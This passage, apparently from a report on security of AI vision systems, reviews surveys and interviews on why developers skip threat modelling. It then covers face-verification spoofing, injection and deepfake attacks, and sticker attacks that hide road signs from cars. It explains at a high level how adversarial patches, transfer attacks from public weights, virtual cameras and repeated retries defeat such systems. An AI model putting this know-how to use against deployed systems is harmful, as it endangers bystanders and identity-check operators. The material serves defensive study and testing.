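A company could also truthfully answer yes to the Forum's question without having a threat model. It might send every AI supplier the same two-page form, but never name an attacker, draw a data-flow diagram or accept a residual risk. A check before deployment may come too late to change the design. The process may not cover every system, either. The Forum's discussion of AI security centres on generative AI and software agents, so many respondents probably had chatbots in mind. If a camera comes as part of a forklift, the company may buy it from the vehicle budget,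 and the people who assess "AI tools" may never hear of it.

### What a wider range of businesses report

A UK government survey from the same autumn produced a much lower figure. *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology and interior ministries (DSIT and the Home Office), covered a representative sample of organisations between August and December 2025. Of the businesses surveyed, 31% were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it, and 24% of that group had practices or processes to manage the security risks.

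Part of the gap between 24% and 64% comes from firms that were only considering AI and so had little reason to have such practices yet. These firms are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if only half the group already used AI, and every firm with practices were in that half, the share among users would be only 48%. The rest of the gap probably reflects which firms answered, since most British businesses are very small and a representative sample includes them in proportion.

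In the same survey, only 15% of businesses reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers. The share was 48% among large businesses and 12% among those with fewer than ten employees. An operator that never reviews its suppliers is unlikely to find out whether the developer of its cameras has a threat model.

DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) comes closest to counting vision systems. It surveyed 350 UK businesses by telephone in early 2024. Of these, 239 were already using AI, and 88 were using "computer vision, image processing and generation". That category covers both a factory that inspects parts and a shop that generates pictures for its adverts. DSIT also didn't report the 88 businesses' security answers separately from those of other AI users.

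Among all AI users, 40% had security practices specifically for AI, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. The share with such practices varied considerably between groups:

| Group of AI users | Share with AI-specific security practices |
|---|---|
| All | 40% |
| Outsourced the development of their AI (only 35 businesses) | 63% |
| Used one type of AI | 35% |
| Bought off-the-shelf products | 31% |
| Had fewer than ten employees | 31% |

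Vision users may well fall below the 40% average. About 60% of them had bought a ready-made system, the highest share for any of the five technologies in the survey, and among the smallest firms the share was 78%. If buyers of vision systems behave like other buyers of ready-made AI, the figure for vision would be closer to 31%. This estimate combines two separate results, and the survey can't confirm it.

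Some of the security practices firms reported would do little to protect a camera. DSIT asked the 150 businesses that had or planned such practices to describe them. The most common answers were firewalls, at 27%, and keeping personal data from third parties, at 19%. Another 29% didn't know what their practices were or would be. A firewall might stop an intruder from reaching the forklift's service page over the network, but it wouldn't stop a poster in the aisle from fooling the forklift's camera system.

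More of the businesses had done work they could use in a threat model. Of all 350, 64% had a written list of their most critical data, systems or assets, the kind of list the forklift team began with. Among the smallest firms, 46% had one.

The two UK surveys do not establish a fall from 40% to 24%. DSIT oversampled large and medium-sized firms in 2024 and warns that the results do not represent businesses in general. The 40% also covers only firms already using AI.

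### What the people who build models report

Two older surveys sampled practitioners instead of companies. They are now mainly of historical interest, but unlike the business surveys, they included questions about specific attacks.

*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online in the second half of 2020, 44 of whom worked with images. The questionnaire explained four attacks: evasion, poisoning, inversion (extracting information about the training data from a model) and impersonation (imitating somebody's data to gain access or target them). For each attack, respondents could answer that they had put protections in place, that they knew the attack but had no protection, or that they didn't know it.

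Twenty-four per cent of respondents had heard of none of the four attacks, which is consistent with Siva Kumar and colleagues' interviews at 28 organisations. For any one attack, only 10% to 20% chose the first answer. The paper's text describes these people as having "implemented an attack", but the questionnaire they saw asked about solutions to prevent one. Going by that wording, at least 80% had no protection against any given attack.

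People who worked with images were not much better informed than the others. Boenisch and colleagues gave each respondent an awareness score, from 0 for the least aware in the sample to 1 for the most aware. The average was 0.41 for people who worked with images and 0.39 for video, compared with 0.50 for audio. Many respondents worked with several kinds of data, so small differences between these averages mean little.

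The survey also shows why it is risky to rely on practitioners' own statements about whether they care about security. Sixty-five per cent called the security of their models important or very important, but this opinion had almost no correlation with how much they knew (r = 0.07).

The situation in 2020 was probably worse than the survey results show. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link to the survey, 94 completed it, and Boenisch and colleagues removed the answers of 11 who were students. The researchers acknowledge that the people who finished may have been more interested in the subject than most.

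*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described what the researchers classed as an attack on machine learning. The others gave too little detail or described ordinary problems such as data breaches and stolen computing power.

Two of the five cases involved vision. The respondents reported image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, though they doubted anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In a third case, similar to that of the dishonest contractor in the forklift example, people hired to label training data felt threatened by automation, and some stalled or sabotaged the work.

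The survey listed seven kinds of security measure for respondents to tick, including documentation, fail-safe plans, incident response and security testing, but not threat modelling. Grosse and colleagues report only how many measures people ticked, not which ones. The average was 3.45 among those who said they knew about attacks on machine learning and 2.72 among the rest. A respondent with three measures could have tested a model against attacks or merely written guidelines. Only 5.7% of the sample, about eight people, worked for organisations whose main field was computer vision.

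Many respondents thought particular attacks did not concern them. The most common reason for dismissing evasion, given in 11 replies, was that an attacker could not reach the data. In a later survey, Grosse and colleagues suggest that low concern may be justified because outsiders get so little access to deployed models. This reasoning is weaker for a camera, since anyone who can walk into view can change its input.

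The most recent study of this kind is too small to update these figures. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni network. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in their machine-learning projects. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%.

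Eight of the professionals had experience with neural networks, and four of those saw possible security issues in convolutional networks, which many image systems use. Among the STRIDE threat categories, respondents considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical for machine learning. These answers show what a few specialists worry about, but not whether anybody had analysed a product.

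### What product documents could reveal

Public documents could provide a more direct count because each one covers a particular product. Developers could report how a model performed under attack in its model card, which briefly describes the model's purpose, training and test results. They could also report this in a product manual or a medical device's public summary. A researcher could then check the documents for a hundred vision products and count how many products have such tests reported.

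A count based on public documents would measure how many threat models are disclosed, and a developer may have good reasons to keep one private, since it lists weaknesses that remain. In the week before Apple published the threat model for its image-matching system, such a count would have recorded the system as having none, even if Apple had already done the analysis.

The opposite error can also occur: a model card might report high robust accuracy for a product that has no threat model in the engineers' sense. A mention of attack testing strongly suggests that somebody considered one kind of attacker, but it is weak evidence of a threat model.

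A buyer would learn more than a researcher from finding no mention of attackers. If neither the public documents nor the supplier's answers to direct questions mention any, the operator has nothing to base its own analysis on, even though the developer may have a threat model it hasn't shared.

### What the figures support, and whom they miss

The firmest figure comes from the UK, where 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI in late 2025 reported having practices for managing its security risks. A threat model is only one such practice, so the share with a threat model is probably lower. Some firms may cover AI in their general security work and answer no to a question about AI, which would make the true share a little higher. Vision systems are probably no better protected than other AI, and perhaps worse because so many buyers choose ready-made products, but no survey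 supports a precise percentage for them.

Several of these samples include few people from small firms. Only five of the 83 practitioners in Boenisch and colleagues' survey worked for companies with ten or fewer employees, and six more were self-employed. Surveys of practitioners also largely miss the buyers of ready-made systems. A warehouse manager who orders forty trucks, for example, doesn't build models and would have no reason to join an online group for people who do. Grosse and colleagues report that nine people they contacted looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the subject irrelevant to them. Such people seem the least likely to have a threat model.

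Some operators may not know that such a survey applies to them. When DSIT telephoned businesses in 2024, it asked for the person responsible for cyber security. Of the 2,193 businesses with a definite outcome, 1,059 dropped out because they said they neither used AI nor planned to. Any of those that had a detection camera on a forklift, but did not think of the camera as AI, would be missing from the figures.

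## Why do teams skip threat modelling?

Some operators have no threat model because they don't realise that their cameras contain AI. Developers know what they have built, so they must have other reasons. The best evidence about those reasons comes from three sets of interviews, published between 2020 and 2023, with people who build or protect machine-learning systems. The interviewers asked mostly about attacks on these systems and defences against them, and much less about threat modelling. The answers are still relevant because people who have never heard of evasion won't list it as a threat, though a team that knows every published attack might still never write a threat model.

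### Knowledge is split between teams

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle and said the security of their AI mattered to their business. Yet only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

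Three organisations said they secured their machine-learning systems and 22 said they did not. Another three, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction instead gives the number of organisations without the right tools as 25 of 28, perhaps because it includes those three.

The interviewers also asked which attack would affect each organisation most.

| Attack | Organisations that chose it |
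|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 10 |
| Model theft | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data) | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out who was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples in digital form | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |
| Attack on the machine-learning supply chain | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one, but the error is too small to matter. Nobody chose physical adversarial examples, such as a printed pattern on a vest. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest this was partly because the organisations had no cars or drones. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms. The table is therefore weak evidence about companies that use cameras to steer machines, and the interviews are now six years old.

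One security analyst named phishing emails and malware as the top threat and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Even an interested security engineer would find that some familiar methods don't work for machine learning. Evtimov and colleagues give checking for invalid inputs and patching as examples. An engineer can make a web form accept only digits, but nobody can write a similar rule to define valid pictures of a warehouse aisle.

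The developers had more training in machine learning than in security. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Of the 14 who returned a questionnaire, 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning, but only six had attended any on security. The researchers asked the interviewees to draw their machine-learning project and mark where someone could attack it.

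Many participants shifted from discussing attacks on the model to discussing ordinary computer security without noticing. One started with evasion and ended up saying that an attacker would need to know which keys the company used. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python package. Both concerns are legitimate, but a developer who confuses the two kinds of security may believe that a good password also protects the model. On the forklift, a password would protect the service page but wouldn't stop an attack that uses a pattern on someone's vest.

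Eleven of the 15 participants drew their project as a sequence of steps, and five showed the larger system around it. These drawings are closer to data-flow diagrams than to the single isolated model shown in most research papers. The developers already had much of what they needed to answer Shostack's first question, "What are we working on?", but they struggled to identify what could go wrong.

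Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, looked more closely at how companies divide the work. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing website Upwork, without mentioning security in the advert. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning, and only one had put any defence in place. A manager who worked on banking models described the security team as "relatively isolated" and had never worked with it on a project.

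Machine-learning staff also knew little about each other's work. One data engineer had little idea what models colleagues would build with the data, and several data scientists didn't know how their data had been collected or checked. Some participants treated their data as safe simply because it came from inside the company or from a client. An attacker who poisons the data exploits this division, because the damage appears in a model built by a different team from the one that handled the data. At the forklift's developer, the people training the detector might receive a folder of labelled photographs and never learn that a contractor labelled them.

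In most of these companies, nobody had the job of protecting the model. One participant told Mink and colleagues that there was "no person as such" responsible for security. Others assigned the task to the security programmer, the IT staff or the web developers, whether or not those people knew anything about machine learning. Only one participant reported a dedicated team.

Freelancers may be more isolated than permanent staff, so these interviews could overstate the problem. Mink and colleagues chose participants for variety and did not try to measure how common each obstacle was. Still, three research groups that recruited participants in different ways all found a gap between security and machine learning.

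Lack of information is probably a weaker explanation today than it was then. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE ATLAS now provides one. Participants in the later interviews complained that research papers were too hard to read, but a developer can now ask a language model to explain them. Somebody still has to be responsible for looking for this information, however, and only about a quarter of UK businesses with an interest in AI had AI security practices in late 2025.

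### Teams leave security to their suppliers

Many of the security analysts in the Microsoft interviews expected algorithms in the machine-learning libraries Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch to be resistant to attacks already. Siva Kumar and colleagues think analysts carry this expectation over from ordinary software, where they assume that large companies test libraries thoroughly before releasing them. One respondent who rented machine learning as a cloud service expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". Sixteen of the 28 organisations built on standard libraries, ten used cloud services and only two built their systems from scratch.

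Suppose a forklift's developer downloads public weights, adds a public dataset to its own worksite photographs and runs the detector with a standard library. The publishers of all three downloads made decisions that affect security. The library's publisher can fix a programming error for every user at once, but it doesn't know the forklift exists, so it can't decide whether the forklift should stop for a poster.

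Whoever trained the public weights chose the training images and decided whether to include adversarial ones. By publishing the weights, they also helped anyone preparing a transfer attack, which is developed on one model and used against another. Further training on worksite photographs changes the network but usually leaves it similar to the original, so an attacker designing an adversarial patch would probably do better with the public model than with an unrelated one.

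The dataset's creators had to decide what counts as a person. They may have told labellers to mark a face on a poster, a pair of legs behind a shelf, or neither. Labelling posters makes it more likely that a poster will stop the truck, while leaving out half-hidden people may make the detector worse at finding a worker who steps out from behind a rack.

The library typically scales each frame to a fixed size, which can reduce a distant worker to a few pixels. It also discards detections below a confidence threshold. Suppose the default is 0.5 and the detector gives a worker in a patterned vest a confidence of 0.45. The worker has been detected, but the library discards the box before it reaches the braking code. An attacker only needs to lower the detector's confidence below this default, which the team deploying the system didn't choose.

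These may all be sensible choices for a general-purpose detector, and the documentation may explain them. But the forklift team didn't make them, so nobody on the team has a reason to ask whether they suit a moving forklift. A supplier's threat model can't make up for this unless the supplier knows how and where the team will use its product.

Some reliance on suppliers is reasonable. A small developer cannot retrain a large network from scratch, and a cloud company has far more security staff. Some customers also continue to think about security after they hand over the work. In the 2024 UK survey, the few firms that outsourced the development of their AI were more likely than AI users in general to have security practices for it. Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed passed responsibility for attacks on machine learning to somebody else, such as a client or another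 team.

Suppliers could also do more. Several people told Mink and colleagues that they would look for defences in their usual libraries or cloud platform, but none of the 21 participants knew of any such tools. Some existed by 2020, when Siva Kumar and colleagues listed three toolkits for testing models against attacks. Teams may not find a separate toolkit unless they already suspect they need one.

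### Managers and clients ask for accuracy

Thirteen of the 14 start-up employees who answered Bieringer and colleagues' questionnaire said performance was among their company's goals for AI. Only six said security was, although they could name several goals.

People tend to test what their managers and clients ask about. The participants in Mink and colleagues' study routinely measured how often their models were right, but only one had tested a model for attacks before release. Others came close to doing so, including one who asked colleagues to feed a new model any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke it. That exercise could have become a security test if the colleagues had worked from a list of likely attackers, because without one people mostly find the failures they happen to think of.

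The same requirements determine what people learn. Participants studied what a project, compliance course or degree required, which seldom included attacks on machine learning. Project requirements often came from clients and managers, who participants thought were unlikely to know about these attacks. Company security training dealt with passwords and phishing.

Only one participant had worked on a task that explicitly included attacks on machine learning. This participant worked in defence, where such attacks were a regular concern, but even there clients often didn't ask for protection, so the team had to raise the subject itself.

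Participants also mentioned time and money. One said that short projects left "no time nor energy" for defences. Another estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. For some financial models, participants considered any loss of accuracy unacceptable because it would directly reduce revenue.

These are serious objections to some defences, and a developer may be right to reject a more robust model that makes more everyday mistakes. They apply less to threat modelling, which takes staff time but doesn't change the model's accuracy. A team can deal with the two highest-scoring threats in the invented forklift example, a covered camera and a stolen password, without hiring a specialist or retraining the detector. But the team has to find those threats first, and a manager who asks only for an accuracy score has no reason to give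 it time to look.

### Attacks leave few traces

None of the 21 people Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Some tracked accuracy or compared new data with last month's, which might reveal a clumsy poisoning attempt. Others waited for customers to complain. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security analysts could not see what machine-learning systems were doing, and recommended that developers log important events in a form that analysts' existing tools can read.

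Evasion is especially hard to detect afterwards. Guessing passwords leaves a trail of failed logins, but if the forklift's detector misses a worker, it records no detection, and the log looks the same as it would for an empty aisle. Even if the camera saves a clip, an engineer may notice the worker's unusual vest and conclude that the training set needs more examples like it. The company then records the incident as a bug and still has no known attacks.

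A team can easily take that zero as evidence of safety. One participant in Bieringer and colleagues' study worked in computer vision at a company whose users could upload images. The participant recognised that some users might try to abuse this, but wasn't really concerned about poisoning because the company had "not observed that much yet". How reliable that conclusion is depends on how well the company monitors for abuse.

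Seven of the 15 participants doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack their systems. One, who worked in healthcare, couldn't see what anybody would gain from fooling the model. Nine believed they already used techniques that worked as defences. Some may have been right, because human review and regular retraining can make an attack harder even if a company introduced them for other reasons.

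The doubters may also be right that nobody is attacking them. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of concern could mean harmful attacks are still rare. But one of their participants, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen many cases of criminals exploiting gaps in AI systems or the processes around them, and thought the criminals probably didn't know that researchers study such attacks. Attacks may be common in some markets and almost absent in others, and a team without monitoring can't tell how common they are in its own.

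### Other people may suffer the harm

A company has less reason to pay for protection if a failure would harm someone else. In the forklift example, a worker on foot is at risk rather than the operator. The developer is even further removed and may hear about an accident only if the operator reports it.

The Microsoft interviews fit this explanation loosely. Organisations cared most about attacks that could breach privacy, and some worried about losing valuable algorithms, both of which would hurt the organisation itself. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that data poisoning ranked first partly because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that publicly embarrassed the company after users taught it to post offensive messages. None of the organisations chose the attack most likely to injure a bystander, but those without cars or drones would have had little reason to choose it.

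None of the three sets of interviews tested whether companies protect themselves better when they bear the loss. Companies also usually bear some of the harm themselves. An employer whose truck injures a worker, for example, may face compensation claims, an investigation and a halt to warehouse work. One way to assess this cause is to look at a kind of vision system whose operator usually loses money when an attack succeeds.

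### Face verification as a test of incentives

Banks and government services use face verification to check the identity of customers they never meet. A customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie. Software checks whether the document looks genuine, whether the two faces match, and whether the selfie shows a live person. If an impostor gets through, the bank may lose money, so it has a direct interest in knowing how the software performs under attack. If incentives affect whether teams test for attacks, these tests should be more common here than for forklift cameras.

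They are well established. An international standard, ISO 30107-3, sets out how to test a system against presentation attacks, such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. As *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) explains, testers report two main error rates:

- Attack error (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine.
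- Genuine-user error (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that the system rejects as attacks.

A developer can usually reduce either the attack error or the share of genuine users rejected at the expense of the other. A system that rejected everybody would have an attack error of zero, but no customer could use it.

Buyers can also consult independent test results. NIST (2023) tested software for detecting presentation attacks in ordinary two-dimensional images. The FIDO Alliance's *Battling deepfakes with certified identity verification* describes an industry certification programme, based on ISO standards, that tests accuracy, liveness and bias at accredited laboratories. The most detailed recent results come from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tests commercial products on volunteers in Maryland.

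#### What the Homeland Security tests found

The department distinguishes active systems, which require the user to do something such as blink or turn their head, from passive ones, which analyse an image or video without requiring any action. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* covers an earlier round of testing, with 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks, and its *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a later one.

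| Round | Type | Systems tested | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Active | 6 | 2 stopped every attack |
| Earlier | Passive | 15 | 2 stopped every attack |
| Later | Active | 6 | 3 met the department's minimum |
| Later | Passive | 12 | 1 met the department's minimum |

The table shows that products vary widely, but not whether they improved, because the two rounds used different pass marks. In the earlier round, the median error on screen and printout attacks was 2%, but one system's was 88%. In the later round, the best passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the department allowed.

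Systems can also cause problems for operators by mistaking genuine users for attackers. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), including a Homeland Security official, tested nine commercial passive systems, eight of them already in use, on 634 volunteers. They took selfies on three smartphones and counted how often each system mistook a real person for an attack. The vendors had configured their systems for a 1% error rate, and the benchmark was a rate under 3% on all three phones.

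Seven of the nine systems met the benchmark in office light with a member of staff guiding the volunteer. Four met it when an app took the picture automatically, and only one met it in low light. One system rejected nobody in office light but rejected 66% of users in low light on one of the phones.

Howard and colleagues did not measure missed attacks. But a bank that turns away two-thirds of its evening customers will probably want to relax the check or find a way around it, and either could help an impostor. The bank can't predict from a test in good light how it will handle that choice.

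#### Where the tests stop

Testers try a limited number of attacks, whereas a fraudster can keep trying. As *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out, online attackers work in private and can repeat an attempt cheaply. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

One active system in the later round accepted 3.3% of attacks and took 23 seconds on average. If attempts were independent, a fraudster would have about an even chance of success within 21 attempts, or roughly eight minutes. Real attempts aren't independent, since a poor mask may fail every time and a fraudster can learn from each rejection. The bank still needs to limit retries, and a liveness test doesn't check whether it does.

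A small test also cannot rule out a substantial error rate. The 2022 paper on active detection describes one test to the ISO standard that used 150 fake samples. Even if a system stopped all 150, its true error rate on such attacks could be as high as about 2%, at 95% confidence. The uncertainty is greater because the samples came from only six people.

An impostor can pass the liveness check by showing his own live face, then rely on his resemblance to the victim to pass the face match. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system in the Homeland Security tests wrongly matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as random pairs. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that matching was otherwise the strongest part of the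 process, with ten of 16 systems meeting the minimum requirements.

A fraudster can also put his own photograph on a forged document, so that his live face matches it. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven document-checking systems accepted too many fakes. The only system that rejected fewer than 1% of genuine documents accepted 13.8% of forged ones. A bank with the best liveness detector on the market could still let this fraudster in, and somebody would have to analyse the whole process to notice the problem.

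An injection attack bypasses the camera and uses software to supply images in its place. Presentation tests use real cameras and physical objects, so a good result is little evidence of how a system handles injected images. European guidance already separates the two types of attack, and *Remote ID Proofing Good Practices* (2024), from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists different controls for each. International standards work on injection is much more recent. *Biometric Standards Update* (Grother, 2025) dates a joint working group of biometrics and computer security experts on injection to 2025.

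CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver's Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) describes criminals who already attack identity checks with a virtual camera, a program that feeds prepared video to the check as if it came from the phone. Other software imitates the phone itself. Some criminals replay stolen footage of the real customer, which a detector for AI-generated faces may not flag.

The identity company Entrust reported that deepfake detections rose 165% in a year, according to CyberSec24. The figure includes only attacks that were caught, so it leaves out those that succeeded. It could have risen because criminals tried more often, companies made more checks, or detectors improved. It is therefore better evidence that criminals use deepfakes than of how fast the problem is growing.

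Testers and operators have begun to respond. In September 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security was widening its RIVR tests to cover deepfakes and AI-generated IDs (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). That month Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, added mobile driver's licences as part of a wider move towards cryptographic and device-based checks (Kimery, 2026, *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*). A digital licence with a cryptographic signature is much harder to forge than a photograph of a plastic card. The identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo also published a taxonomy of selfie fraud that month, because the industry lacked a common language for it (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*).

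#### How far the incentive explanation holds

Face verification supports the idea that companies test more when attacks cost them money. But banks are also legally required to check their customers' identities, and the attack is easy to imagine, since anyone can hold up a photograph. The government also paid for the Homeland Security tests. Any of these could partly explain why face verification is tested more than forklift systems.

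Incentives also haven't kept weak products off the market, perhaps because buyers can't identify them. Homeland Security hides vendors' names in its results, and vendors with good scores identify themselves. A bank whose supplier stays silent can't tell whether it bought the median system or the one that missed 88% of simple attacks. Because the bank bears the loss, it has a reason to ask, and it can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't answer.

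Tests may make it easier to skip threat modelling. A bank can cite a certificate for liveness detection as evidence of security, although a forged document, a virtual camera or unlimited retries could still defeat the process. Nobody appears to have measured how many operators of face verification have a threat model that covers all three.

### Researchers publish more attacks than defences

Researchers may also be partly to blame if they give industry alarming attacks but few usable remedies. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) hand-sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, and counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Zhang could calculate the ratio for 15 of a further 21 surveys, and it averaged 2.15 to 1.

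The imbalance was far greater in computer vision, where attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 4.64 to 1 at CVPR, 10 to 1 at ICCV and 17 to 1 at ECCV, the field's three leading conferences. At general machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers slightly outnumbered attack papers.

Zhang argues that attack papers and defence papers face different standards. A researcher can publish an attack after breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a defence to work across many models, withstand attackers who know about it and preserve accuracy. Another researcher may still break it the following year. Building a protection into a product also costs more than showing in a laboratory that the product needs one.

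The ratios for vision are less reliable than they look. Zhang counted only papers that certain reviews had cited, not everything the conferences had published. One review, of black-box adversarial attacks, cited more than 34 attack papers for every defence paper. A few reviews like this could account for much of the imbalance at the vision conferences. Companies also keep many of their defences secret, as Zhang acknowledges, so the public literature understates what they use.

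Some evidence suggests that the imbalance affects what developers know. Three participants in Mink and colleagues' study had learned about attacks on machine learning in university courses. All three could name at least one threat to real systems, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Another participant had learned about the subject from podcasts that covered attacks more than defences. Developers who know about attacks but not defences may well conclude that nothing can be done.

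This might explain why teams don't install defences, but it doesn't explain well why they skip threat modelling. A long list of published attacks should make threat modelling easier, because a team can use it to identify threats. The team can also respond to a threat without a research breakthrough, for example by lowering a speed limit, adding a second sensor or accepting the risk in writing. More defence research would help most once the team has found a threat and wants to reduce it.

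### Which causes have the best evidence?

None of these studies compared teams that do threat modelling with similar teams that don't, so they can't show how much difference any cause makes. The ranking below reflects how directly the evidence bears on each cause.

1. **Divided knowledge and unclear responsibility.** All three sets of interviews support this cause, and the participants described it in their own workplaces. Responsibility probably matters more now that information is easier to find.
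2. **Requirements that mention only accuracy.** Two of the interview studies support this directly. The one participant whose work explicitly included attacks was in defence, where the threat was familiar.
3. **Few visible attacks.** None of the 21 people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored for attacks, and about half of Bieringer and colleagues' participants doubted that attackers would bother. The interviews can't separate unseen attacks from attacks that never happened.
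4. **Reliance on suppliers.** Many analysts assumed that popular libraries were already secure, but Siva Kumar and colleagues didn't report how many. The UK firms that outsourced development point the other way.
5. **Harm to other people.** Face verification fits this explanation, but so do several alternatives, and no study here measured it in machines such as forklifts.
6. **Too little defence research.** The imbalance in published papers is real, at least in the reviews that Zhang examined. Its connection to missing threat models is the weakest of the six.

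## How well do attacks work against vision systems in use?

Researchers can check whether developers are right to doubt attackers' abilities by trying published attacks on finished products, but few papers do this. Most report how often a printed pattern fools a downloaded model, rather than a complete vision pipeline, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

### Stickers on road signs

Many new cars have a windscreen camera that reads road signs and displays them to the driver. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers could hide a sign from four such cars. The cars dated from 2023 or 2024 and came from brands among the 15 bestsellers in the United States. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs (one does both), which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

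Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had already hidden a physical sign from a model other than the one used to create the attack. None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. They repeated part of each original experiment on public models. Their version of RP2 succeeded in 60.5% of cases (63.5% in the original paper), SIB in 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE in 98.7% (98.8%). Errors in the rebuilt attacks therefore probably don't explain the results on the cars.

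The researchers prepared every attack on two public detectors, Faster R-CNN and one from the YOLO family. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions made 30 combinations, and they tried each one three times. They ran the tests on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph (8 km/h) from about 50 metres away. An attack counted as a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. With clean signs, the cars passed all 15 drives.

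| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The other 28 combinations had no effect. Published success rates did not predict which attacks would work on these cars. FTE had by far the highest published rate, and its inventors had used it to fool one unnamed commercial car, but it never worked here. One of the two successes came from RP2, which had the lowest published rate.

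Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and both worked on three drives out of three. The same car's speed limit recognition resisted everything. The 90 drives therefore produced six successes, in two complete sets of three. If each drive had carried the same independent risk, the probability of that pattern would have been

C(30, 2) / C(90, 6) = 435 / 622,614,630 ≈ 0.0000007

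or less than one in a million. So 6.67% is not the chance that a sticker will work on a given car. Most of the functions seem to resist these stickers nearly always, and one of them fails reliably against two. Face verification products vary in much the same way.

Three drives per combination is still a small number. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as high as 63% after no successes in three drives, and as low as 37% after three. Wang and colleagues say they could not do the 30 or more drives per combination that proper statistics would need, and point out that earlier researchers tried each attack on a car only once. Other claims about products in use have even less evidence behind them. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a security professional, declared a Def Con demonstration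 against a Flock number-plate camera effective.

Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which looks too high. To keep the cars anonymous, they name five models and say they tested four of them. The 33.2% includes every car the five brands sold. Without the untested brand, the share would be between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was, and even that range is right only if each brand uses the same system in all its models.

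The attacker in these tests also had a hard task, because he prepared his stickers on public models and never saw how the car reacted. Someone who bought the same car could spend months adjusting a sticker until it worked, and the study doesn't show how well such an attacker would do.

### Why a remembered sign is harder to hide

Wang and colleagues suspect that one major reason for the failures is that cars remember signs they have already detected. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where it had stood. Even after 60 seconds, three of the four cars reacted to the missing sign in every trial. Ordinary object tracking, which helps software follow an object through a few missed frames, typically lasts no more than three seconds. These cars instead kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

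This is sensible for speed limits, because a new limit applies only beyond the sign. It also means that one clear look is enough for the car. Suppose the camera gets n looks at a sign on the way past, and the attack succeeds on each look with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time:

P(sign stays hidden) = pⁿ

To make the car display a sign that isn't there, the attack needs to succeed only once, so the formula is the same as for repeated attempts at a liveness check:

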